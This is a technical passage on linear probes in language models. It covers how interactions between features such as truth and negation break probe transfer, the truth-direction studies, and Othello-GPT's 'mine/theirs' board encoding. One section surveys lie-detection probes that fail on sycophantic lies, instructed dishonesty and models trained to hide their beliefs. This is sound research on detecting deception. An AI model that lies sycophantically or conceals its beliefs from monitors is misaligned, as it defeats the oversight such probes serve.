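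If α and γ are perpendicular, the average scores of true and false statements differ by

- 2w·(α - γ) = 2(|α|² + |γ|²) without "not"
- 2w·(α + γ) = 2(|α|² - |γ|²) with "not"

On statements with "not", the probe therefore performs at chance if α and γ are equally long. If γ is longer, the probe tends to call true statements false and false statements true. The second formula holds even if α and γ are not perpendicular, because the terms containing α·γ cancel.

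The accuracy also depends on how much the activations scatter. Suppose they are normally distributed around the four averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, β is perpendicular to α and γ, and half the statements are true. The accuracy is then Φ(√(|α|² + |γ|²)) without "not" and Φ((|α|² - |γ|²)/√(|α|² + |γ|²)) with it, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The last column of the table is for a probe trained on equal numbers of statements with and without "not". The interaction averages out over these statements, so the probe's weights are α.

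| Length of α | Length of γ | Trained and tested without "not" | Trained without, tested with "not" | Trained on both, tested on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50.0% |

Accuracy on the training condition gives no warning, since it is at least 97.7% in every row.

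A probe can also fail for the simpler reason that its threshold is in the wrong place. If w·β is not zero, adding "not" shifts every score by 2w·β. The probe may still rank true statements above false ones, so AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, does not detect this failure.

### What Marks and Shah each got right

Shah replied to Marks that probes can still transfer if single features are more salient than their interactions. The second row of the table, where α is twice as long as γ, illustrates this. The probe loses about 8 percentage points, far from the collapse that Marks's argument predicted. But Marks had also said that some damage would remain in this case, and the formula is consistent with that.

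The gap between true and false statements shrinks further when the test data differ from the training data in several ways at once. Suppose truth interacts with each of k features, and the interaction vectors are perpendicular to one another and to α, each a quarter as long as α. If all k features are constant in training and have the opposite value in testing, the gap is proportional to |α|²(1 - k/16), which is zero at k = 16. If the interactions were a thirteenth as long as α, as in the attention example, closing the gap would take 169 such features.

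Salience also doesn't fully determine what a probe finds, because a short interaction can dominate the probe if there is little noise along it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) proved in *The Geometry of Truth* that for two normally distributed classes with the same spread, logistic regression on average finds the difference between the class means multiplied by the inverse of the noise covariance. When the noise is independent in each coordinate, this divides each coordinate of the difference by its noise variance.

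For example, α could be (2, 0) and γ could be (0, 1), with a noise standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 1/4 in the second. The interaction contributes only a quarter as much variance as the main effect. A probe that uses the difference between the means has weights (2, -1) and scores 93% on the other condition. Logistic regression gives (2, -16) and scores 0.4% there, although it scored higher in training (nearly 100%, compared with 99.3%). A penalty on large weights would move the logistic regression solution back towards (2, -1). Shah's argument therefore holds only if the interaction is shorter than the main effect when each is measured relative to the noise in its own direction.

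Marks considered this a new kind of failure. Researchers already worried about features that correlate with truth in the training data, but here the harm comes from an unrelated feature that doesn't vary in that data. Shah thought it was the same kind of failure, because a and ab correlate perfectly when b is constant. Marks agreed that one could describe it this way, but doubted that researchers could fix it with better data, because they would have to control for arbitrary Boolean combinations of features.

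The data problem is more manageable if the features vary. When a researcher assigns b and another feature c at random, independently of truth, the averages of b, c and bc are close to zero. The interactions of truth with b, with c and with their XOR then contribute almost nothing to the mean difference, so the researcher doesn't need to list them. But the researcher still has to know that b and c exist and be able to vary them.

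In Marks's data, a truth probe transferred well between names but less well from plain to negated statements. Transfer between names depends on the interaction of truth with the name, which is a different vector from the one for "Alice XOR not". The accuracy of probes for "Alice XOR not" was therefore no reason to expect a truth probe to fail on Bob's statements. The interaction of truth with "not" is a special case because it has its own meaning.

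### Early failures on negated statements

Probes were already known to have trouble with "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had designed to detect whether a language model treats a statement as true. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers and had performed well on topics absent from its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements. The ranges below cover the three layers.

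| Training statements | Negated science facts | Negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|
| Without negation, from other topics | 37% to 41% | 43% to 56% |
| Without negation, from all topics, plus negated statements from the other topic in this table | 53% to 60% | 57% to 63% |

On the same topics without negation, the probes scored 81% to 83% for science and 72% to 77% for companies. Five of the six scores in the first row are below chance, as one would expect if the probes relied partly on something that "not" reverses. The formula for w doesn't strictly apply, because these probes were nonlinear.

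Levinstein and Herrmann took the second row as evidence that the probes had not found a representation of truth, but the training data may explain part of the poor result. For the science test, the probes saw 550 negated statements among more than 16,000 others, or about 3%. If a share q of the training statements contains "not", the mean difference points along α - (1 - 2q)γ. With q = 0.03, this is α - 0.94γ, close to the α - γ obtained without negated statements, so adding so few would hardly change a mean-difference probe.

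Marks and Tegmark responded to such failures with simpler data. They used fixed templates to write statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and made opposites by inserting "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller". They used the three sizes of LLaMA-2 and, for the two smaller ones, usually read the activations at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. They had separately found that, in the 13B model, copying the activations around that position from a true statement into the processing of a false one changed whether the model output "TRUE" or "FALSE".

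In LLaMA-2-13B, the axis separating true from false statements about cities and the axis for their negations pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were perpendicular around layer 12, and aligned in later layers. These axes are α - γ and α + γ, where α is the main effect and γ is the interaction. If α and γ are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between the axes is (|α|² - |γ|²)/(|α|² + |γ|²). The interaction would then be longer than the main effect in early layers, the same length around layer 12, and shorter in later layers.

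Marks and Tegmark suggested that early layers represent something like close association. "Paris" and "France" are associated whether the statement says that Paris is in France or that it is not. Let r be +1 if the city is in the country and -1 otherwise. Then r = -ab, so γ, the interaction of truth with negation, is also the sign-reversed main effect of association. Truth is in turn the product -rb, an interaction of association with negation. On this reading, early layers hold the association, and later layers combine it with "not" to obtain the truth value. Shah expected an XOR to be salient when it is useful for predicting text, as this product is.

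"Not" can also reverse the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability a model assigns to it. For example, LLaMA-2-70B considers "France" the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the statement false. The model's correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for statements about cities but -0.63 for their negations, and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words but -0.89 for their negations. But probability alone can't explain the truth probes. Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and these classified statements as true or false less accurately than chance on some datasets where probability and truth were anti-correlated.

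Adding opposite statements to the training data improved average accuracy on other datasets. For cities, the improvement came largely from better results on Spanish statements with "not". Training on "larger" and "smaller" statements together also helped, although both differ greatly in form from the other statements. In the two bigger models, probes trained on these comparisons classified the Spanish statements with over 95% accuracy.

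Marks and Tegmark then shifted the activations along the probes' directions and measured how much this changed the model's judgement of Spanish statements. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it labels false ones. All results are for probes based on the difference between the means.

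| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The last row shows that more varied data can weaken the effect on the output. In the 13B model, adding the "smaller" statements cut this effect by more than half in one direction and by a third in the other, even though it made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation. Logistic regression probes classified these statements about as well as the mean-difference probes but usually affected the output less. For cities, their effects in the 13B model were only 0.13 and 0.19.

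### A truth direction that flips with "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned these observations into an explicit model. For statement j in dataset i, they approximate the activation as

μᵢ + τᵢⱼt_G + τᵢⱼpᵢt_P

Here τ is +1 for true and -1 for false, and p, the polarity, is +1 for affirmative statements and -1 for negated ones. Each dataset has a single topic and polarity, and μᵢ is the mean of dataset i. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

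The term with t_P is an interaction. Since τ = a and p = -b, it equals -ab·t_P, so γ = -t_P and α = t_G. The main effect of negation is part of μᵢ. The fitting procedure confirms this. Bürger and colleagues subtract each dataset's mean and estimate both vectors by least squares. If d₊ is half the difference between true and false statements without "not", and d₋ is the same for negated statements, balanced data give

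- t_G = (d₊ + d₋)/2
- t_P = (d₊ - d₋)/2

These are the signed averages that define α and γ, with the sign of γ reversed. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds d₊ = t_G + t_P, which is α - γ again.

They fitted the model to layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using six topics that included cities, animals and chemical elements. t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, with or without "not". Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The direction learned from affirmative statements alone did not separate true negated statements from false ones, as the formula predicts when α and γ have about the same length.

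After Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations of true and false statements within each topic, two principal components explained over 60% of the remaining variance. The components closely matched t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no third large component. Bürger and colleagues also found a similar pair of directions in several other models, including LLaMA2-13B and Mistral 7B. But after they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so the model also encodes something topic-specific that correlates with truth.

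Their classifier, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), estimates t_G and a separate direction for negation. It fits a logistic regression to activations' projections onto these two directions. The projection onto the negation direction corrects the threshold for the shift that "not" causes. TTPD discards t_P, so it uses the main effects of truth and negation but not their interaction.

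Bürger and colleagues compared the probe with three others, all trained on statements with and without "not". One test used topics absent from the training data. Another used the model's short replies in role-play, such as an estate agent's denial that a house has termites. They sorted these replies by hand, and the table covers the 49 that were clearly lies and the 55 that were clearly truthful.

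| Method | Unseen topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% ± 0.2 | 93.8% ± 1.5 |
| Difference between means | 92.2% ± 0.4 | 90.5% ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% ± 0.7 | 79% ± 8 |
| CCS | 84.8% ± 6.4 | 73% ± 12 |

Ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD on new topics, so balanced training data was enough there without an explicit model of the interaction. On the role-play replies, the mean-based methods transferred much better than logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues attribute the difference to TTPD learning the direction first and the threshold afterwards. Logistic regression's direction may also have depended on low-noise features of the training statements, as in the numerical example above, but they did not test this.

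TTPD's errors on the replies came mainly from where the threshold was set. Lies and truthful replies were almost perfectly ranked along t_G, but six to eight of the roughly eight misclassified replies were lies classified as truthful. The model also lied mostly in scenarios that gave it a reason to, so a probe could partly succeed by detecting the incentive. TTPD scored 82% on honest replies given despite an incentive to lie, which is evidence against this, but there were only six such replies. It scored only 59% on 18 more ambiguous lies.

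### The same comparison at every layer

Bürger and colleagues used one layer per model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the comparison across all layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on these statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes transferred well to negated statements.

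The lengths of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and after that t_G explained the larger share. If these shares are roughly proportional to |γ|² and |α|², the formula predicts reversed answers at layer 7, chance accuracy at layer 12 and good transfer in later layers. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure at layer 12 as a stage in the computation of truth rather than a fixed property of the model.

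This makes Levinstein and Herrmann's results harder to explain, because they probed late layers and still found scores below chance. They probed the last word instead of the full stop, but this choice made little difference in preliminary tests. Their more flexible probes or older model could be responsible for the low scores.

Choosing a later layer doesn't solve every transfer problem. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, probes trained with the question were almost perpendicular to those trained on bare statements. Yet probes trained on bare statements transferred badly to statements with the question in only some layers, so the angle between two probes' weights doesn't reliably predict transfer.

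Probes trained on easier tasks transferred poorly to harder ones. One task asked whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on this task had an AUROC of 0.82, while a probe trained on a version with only two cities reached 0.57 on it. In arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65. True and false statements overlap more in the activations for harder tasks, so an interaction between truth and difficulty is only one possible cause of the poor transfer.

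### Deception and the limits of varied training data

The reason for a falsehood often changes between a lie detector's training and its use. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type transferred well to the others.

Such probes mostly failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to a science question because a user who claims expertise prefers another. The other uses prompts that instruct the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie here because it violates the user's expectation. The labels are therefore the reverse of truth, and a probe that tracked truth perfectly would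 have an AUROC of 0. A result of 0.55 shows that these probes tracked neither truth nor the user's expectation.

In the opposite direction, a probe trained on the dishonest-person data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. For mean-difference probes, the formula gives the same gap whichever condition the probe is trained on. But Ying and colleagues used logistic regression, whose weights depend on the noise in the training data, so different noise in the two datasets could explain why the results differ by direction.

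They could predict nearly all the variation in transfer from a modified cosine between the weights of two probes, one trained on the source data and one on the test data:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since the second probe is nearly perfect on that data, any probe whose scores correlate with it must do well too. The measure explains why ordinary angles mislead, but one needs labels from the test condition to compute it.

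Ying and colleagues tested a single linear probe trained on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. Training on varied data can therefore produce a direction that works across datasets, even where a probe trained on one dataset fails on another. However, the training data included labelled examples of every kind of lie in the tests, so the result doesn't show that the probe would detect a new kind.

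The general direction was also less useful for changing the model's behaviour. Shifting activations along directions specific to one dataset raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while shifting them along the general direction slightly worsened performance. Further training after a researcher has fitted a probe can also change how well the probe works. Probes for ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in Llama 70B before its chat training and 0.62 afterwards.

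Varied data also lowers a probe's accuracy. A probe that must work with and without "not" can no longer use γ, which helped it on plain statements. In the table of simulated accuracies, this lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point when α is 2 and γ is 1, but by almost 15 when the lengths are swapped. A non-linear classifier could avoid the loss by checking for "not" and then choosing the sign of γ. Bürger and colleagues noted that a classifier could be much more accurate on Gemma-7B's activations if it used t_P as well as t_G.

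Even a direction that transfers well may not be accurate enough for monitoring. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger and colleagues' model to Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish words with and without "not", then froze the direction and applied it in 15 models. On other true and false statements, its AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. The median detection rate was only 50% at a 1% false positive rate and 76% at a 5% false positive rate. Normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.96 would give about 56% and 80%, so the overlap in scores implied by this AUROC accounts for most of the missed detections.

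Detection was worse when researchers had trained the model to hide what it believed. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes 13 such models, whose hidden beliefs the researchers verified in the reasoning the models wrote out before answering. Many earlier test models had not clearly believed the opposite of what they said, which makes results on them hard to interpret. On the new models, two kinds of activation probe and a classifier based on output probabilities all lost much of their accuracy. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still performed well, with an accuracy of 82% averaged over the two classes. The researchers caution that their verification had favoured models whose beliefs show in that reasoning.

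Probes can be compared with simpler methods, such as asking a model whether its own statements were truthful. In a 2025 post, Anthropic reported that this gave an average AUROC of 0.82 in tests that included models trained to lie, and that additional training for honesty raised it to 0.88. The models trained to lie had not learned to defend their lies when questioned in other contexts, so asking might work less well on a model that had.

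## Board colours in an Othello-playing model

For the statements about cities, truth, negation and association are each, up to a sign, the product of the other two, so a researcher could start from any two and call the third an interaction. A similar choice affected whether researchers found a linear encoding in a model trained on the board game Othello. One group probed it for black and white discs and concluded that its encoding was non-linear. Another group probed the same model for which discs belonged to the player about to move and found a linear encoding.

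### A model trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. It reads a list of moves, each a token such as "A4", and is trained only to predict the next one. It received neither the rules nor any picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four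 possible opening moves still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the activations. The non-linear probes had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The table gives the range of error rates across the eight layers.

| Probe for empty, black or white | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% to 23.1% | 26.7% to 28.9% |
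| Non-linear | 1.7% to 11.3% | 25.4% to 26.4% |

The linear probes did even worse on colour than these figures suggest. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, so discs occupy 47% of the squares on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time. The linear probes barely beat this, and part of their small advantage may come from information about whose turn it is. The player who has just moved has turned some discs to their own colour, so whose turn it is gives a weak clue to the colour of each disc.

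Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. They also showed that the model used this representation to predict moves. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe classified one square differently, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment.

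### Mine and theirs

Nanda found the explanation while studying a single neuron in the same model (*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*). When black was to play, the neuron responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on the next square along the diagonal. When white was to play, it responded to the opposite colours. In both cases, the opponent's disc lay between an empty square and a disc belonging to the player about to move, so the empty square was a legal move. The neuron raised the model's score for that move.

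Nanda inferred that the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). For an occupied square, let m be +1 for "mine" and -1 for "theirs", let t be +1 if black is to play and -1 if white is, and let c be +1 for a black disc and -1 for a white one. There are four cases:

| To play | Disc | Owner | t | m | c = mt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 |
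| black | white | theirs | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| white | black | theirs | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| white | white | mine | -1 | +1 | -1 |

A disc is white when exactly one of "mine" and "black to play" is true, so "white" is their XOR. Suppose that owner and turn do not interact, so that the average activation is μ + mα + tβ, where m is 1 for "mine" and -1 otherwise, and t is 1 for "black to play" and -1 otherwise. The averages for black discs are then μ + α + β and μ - α - β, which are opposite corners of a parallelogram, and those for white discs are the other two corners, μ - α + β and μ + α - β. If the four cases are equally common, both colours have the mean μ, just as the classes of a concept have equal means after linear erasure. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, no linear probe trained with a convex loss can then do better than a constant guess.

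A non-linear probe can recover a piece's colour. Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probe had learned to read who owned the piece and whose turn it was, and compute the XOR of the two.

If black is to play in every example, t is constant and c equals m. The difference between black and white discs is then 2α, and a linear probe for "black" works. If white is to play in every example, the difference is -2α, and a linear probe also works but needs weights of the opposite sign. Nanda trained separate probes on the two sets of moves, leaving out the beginning and end of each game. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their weights were nearly the negatives of each other. Each also worked on the other player's moves if he reversed its answers, though less well in the corners of the board.

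The same four averages fit three descriptions:

| Starting features | Main effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and turn | α for owner, β for turn | none |
| Colour and turn | none for colour, β for turn | α |
| Colour and owner | none for colour, α for owner | β |

Because m = ct, the vector α is a main effect in one description and an interaction in another. So whether a set of activations contains an interaction depends on which features we use to describe it. A linear probe can read owner and turn but not colour, whichever description we use.

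Describing discs by owner (current player or opponent) is more useful for explaining the model than describing them by colour. A move that is legal for black would be legal for white if every disc changed colour, so the rules depend on owner, not colour. One neuron can detect a legal move for both players if the feature is owner, but if it is colour, the model would need one neuron for each player or a neuron that also takes the turn into account.

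### Accuracy and interventions

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on all moves at once, with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty". These probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", linear probes reached 75.0% and non-linear probes reached 98.7%. Changing the labels raised accuracy slightly more than making the probe non-linear did.

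Their comparison with an untrained network is hard to interpret because they report that it scores 34% to 37%, less than the 53% that always answering "empty" would score. Li and colleagues' untrained baseline of about 72% is more plausible, and the trained model's 99.6% is still far above it.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added them to the activations. For example, they added the "mine" direction for a square that held an opposing disc. This takes one vector addition per layer instead of several rounds of gradient descent.

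| Average number of wrong or missing moves | No edit | Non-linear probe, gradient descent | Linear direction, addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Making an occupied square empty | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The model's predictions matched the altered board almost perfectly, so the model uses the directions when predicting. The edit worked only when the researchers applied it to enough layers, perhaps because later layers can otherwise restore the original board from information still in the activations.

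The model probably doesn't rely only on its internal representation of the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct list of moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the board representation still worked in this part of the game, reducing the average error from 1.99 to 0.11.

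The change of variables also affects which labels change after a move. Only the trapped discs change colour, but every other disc already on the board switches between "mine" and "theirs" when the turn passes. The trapped discs stay "theirs", because they belonged to the opponent before the move and belong to the next player's opponent after it. A program that updated the board move by move would have to reverse almost every label each time. Othello-GPT doesn't work that way, because a transformer processes all the moves in a game in parallel. Some of its attention heads attend only to every other move, which separates the two players' moves without reference to black or white.

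The result bears on the strongest claim Marks considered, which is that a linear probe can read the XOR of any two features it can read separately. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe can read the owner of a disc but almost nothing of its colour. The turn must be present in some form, or the non-linear probe couldn't work out colours. If a linear probe can read the turn too, the claim is false for this model. A likely reason is that a neuron that detects legal moves from owners doesn't need the turn, so it creates no interaction between the two. Storing the colours would also take up to 64 more dimensions, and Nanda estimated that the board already takes 128 of the 512, two for each square.

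Later work supports the main finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear encoding generally becomes clearer in later layers of deeper models, and that editing it changes the predicted moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello. They report matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

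Nanda and colleagues warn that probing for the features a person finds natural can lead to the wrong conclusion. They imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This neuron encodes distance non-linearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

### Binding a label to a square

So far, the features in each interaction have had two values. A full description of an Othello board combines 64 squares with three labels, which gives 192 possible facts, such as "D3 is mine". Separate linear probes use one direction for each fact, but a list of these directions does not show that "D3 is mine" and "D3 is empty" concern the same square, or that "D3 is mine" and "E3 is mine" share a label.

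A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky developed for neural networks in 1990, builds each fact from shared parts. Every square s has a vector r_s and every label c has a vector f_c. To bind a label to a square, one takes their outer product, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in r_s times the j-th number in f_c. The board is the sum of these tables over all squares:

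B = Σₛ r_s f_c(s)ᵀ

where c(s) is the label of square s. Smolensky's terms for the two kinds of vector are roles and fillers.

For example, a board might have two squares, with r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1), and label vectors (1, 0) for "empty", (0, 1) for "mine" and (0, -1) for "theirs". If the first square is "mine" and the second is empty, the rows of B are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying B by r₁ picks out the first row, which is the vector for "mine". If the two squares swap labels, the rows swap too. Adding the square and label vectors instead of multiplying them would give the same total for both boards, so the total would not show which square had the disc.

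Binding extends the interaction term to features with many values. If the two vectors are (1, a) and (1, b), their outer product has entries 1, a, b and ab. Multiplying these by μ, α, β and γ and adding the results gives the formula for a pair of two-valued features.

### One probe with shared parts

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) trains a probe of this form on Othello-GPT. The probe learns a vector r_s for each square s, a vector f_c for each label c, and a linear map from the activation to a binding matrix B. The score for label c on square s is r_sᵀBf_c. Training adjusts the vectors and the map together so that the correct label scores highest.

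After training, the square and label vectors are fixed, so each score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The probe is therefore a set of 192 linear probes built from these shared vectors, and it can't recover anything that separate linear probes couldn't. It tests whether those probes have a common structure.

With 52 numbers per square vector and two per label vector, the probe matched the 99% accuracy of separate linear probes, using 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Most of this saving comes from redundancy in the separate probes, not from shared squares. Adding the same amount to all three scores for a square doesn't change the answer, so separate probes need only two directions per square, or 65,536 weights in total. Compared with that figure, the saving is 14%.

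Lee and colleagues also tested whether simply compressing the separate probes would work as well. They approximated the probes' weights with a lower-rank matrix, which limits how many independent directions the probes can use. With about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, the approximation reached only 85%, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. However, the comparison favours the tensor product probe, which was trained for accuracy, while the low-rank matrix only approximated the weights of existing probes. Training a low-rank probe from the start would be a fairer test.

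The separate probes' directions can be computed from the tensor product probe's parameters by passing each r_s f_cᵀ back through the linear map. With 64-dimensional square vectors, the computed directions matched those of the independently trained probes almost perfectly. This match is uninformative because 64 dimensions are enough to give every square its own axis, and the tensor product probe is then only another form of the separate probes. The match was still close with 56 dimensions, which force some squares to share dimensions.

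One axis of the learned label vectors also separates empty squares from occupied ones, and another separates "mine" from "theirs". About 60% of the squares with vectors closest to a given square's were its neighbours on the board. The distance between squares, counted in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for a control probe trained on the same boards but with a random vector for each square and label in place of the model's activations. Part of the geometry therefore comes from correlations between nearby squares in real games and from the way the probe compresses them.

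The remaining difference suggests that the model's own encoding reflects the layout of the board. But the similarity between square vectors is not fixed because, as Lee and colleagues point out, one can transform the vectors and adjust the linear map to compensate without changing any score.

Replacing one label vector with another in B and converting the change back into activations altered the model's moves as intended, with almost no errors. Adding the separate probes' directions worked about as well, so this result doesn't favour either description. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or keeps separate representations of squares and labels.

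The result also depends on the choice of labels. If the labels had been black and white, describing the same activations would have required a product of the square, the colour and the turn.

### From sequences to sentences

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, worked in the opposite direction. They fitted a formula that predicts a network's activation from the contents of its input:

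h ≈ W·vec(Σ f rᵀ) + b

Here f is the vector for an item, r is the vector for its position or grammatical role, and vec flattens the table into one long list. The linear probes were derived from this formula without being trained as classifiers. Each probe approximately reverses W to recover the table. It then multiplies the table by a vector that keeps the item at one position and cancels the others, and finds the item whose vector best matches the result.

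The first networks were small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They learned to copy or reverse sequences of six items from a vocabulary of 20. Zhang and McCoy also used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For the language model Qwen3-8B, they used the activation at the full stop. ModernBERT and EmbeddingGemma turn a whole sentence into one vector. The table gives ranges over positions and both tasks for the sequences, and separate figures for the subject, verb and object of the sentences.

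| Network | Trained probes | Derived probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 99.8% to 100% | 93.2% to 100% |
| GRU, a recurrent network with gates | 58.7% to 100% | 57.3% to 100% |
| LSTM, another gated network | 65.9% to 100% | 63.5% to 100% |
| ModernBERT | 99.3%, 100%, 96.5% | 89.6%, 98.0%, 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8%, 100%, 99.9% | 100%, 99.8%, 99.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9%, 100%, 99.9% | 99.7%, 100%, 98.3% |

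The derived probes mostly did well and badly at the same positions as the trained ones. At one position in the LSTM, the derived probe scored 75.6% and the trained one 65.9%, so the trained probe had not found the best linear readout. When Zhang and McCoy replaced the activation in the gated networks with the formula's prediction, the networks still produced almost every sequence correctly, so the low probe scores in those networks do not mean that the items were missing.

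These accuracies are weak evidence that items share parts across positions. In the sentence experiments, the word vectors had at least 128 dimensions, more than the 82 words, and the role vectors had four dimensions for three roles. With these sizes, W can assign any vector to each combination of word and role, so the formula is as flexible as a list of separate directions. The same was true of Lee and colleagues' probe with 64 dimensions per square. A better test is to leave some combinations out of the fitting, because a list of separate directions would have no entry for them. Zhang and McCoy report that their formula generalised to such combinations in an exploratory experiment.

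The same flexibility lets us estimate how much the words in a sentence interact. Every sentence has the same template, so the activation at the full stop depends only on the subject, the verb and the object. The formula can represent any main effect of each, but no interaction between them. It explained 71% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, 64% in OLMo-2-13B and 74% in GPT-OSS-20B. The remaining 26% to 36% must come from interactions between the words or from imperfect fitting. Zhang and McCoy did not separate these two sources, but also fitting the products of subject, verb and object would do so.

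Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the models use the part that the formula captures. Each prompt described who would see whom, and the model had to complete a passive version with the original subject. A standard test replaces an activation with one from a prompt with a different subject. They instead used the formula to calculate how changing the subject would change the activation. The two methods' effects on the output correlated above 0.999 across layers and positions in all three models. The models only had to repeat the subject, so the test provides little evidence about interactions between subject, verb and object.

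In both 2026 papers, the researchers specified the roles and fillers in advance, and the inputs had a fixed structure. Ordinary text has clauses inside clauses, and nobody has a complete list of the roles a language model might use. The binding matrix could also be too large to store in full. Binding 1,000-dimensional word vectors to 20 independent roles would give 20,000 products, about four times the number of dimensions in Llama 2 13B's hidden state. A large model would have to compress the matrix by letting combinations overlap or leaving some out. Neither paper tests whether large models do this on ordinary text, or whether they bind words to roles at all when a sentence doesn't follow a template.

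## Recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex and hippocampus

Zhang and McCoy's formula divided an activation into a contribution from each word and a remainder that may contain interactions. Neuroscientists were dividing the activity of animal brains in a similar way more than a decade earlier. They record how often individual neurons fire during a task and treat the firing rates of N neurons as a point in N-dimensional space, so the same definitions of main effects, interactions and linear probes apply. Many of the recordings come from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to apply rules and plan actions, and from the hippocampus, which is essential for memory. Neuroscientists were the first to measure how encoding many combinations can conflict with transfer across conditions.

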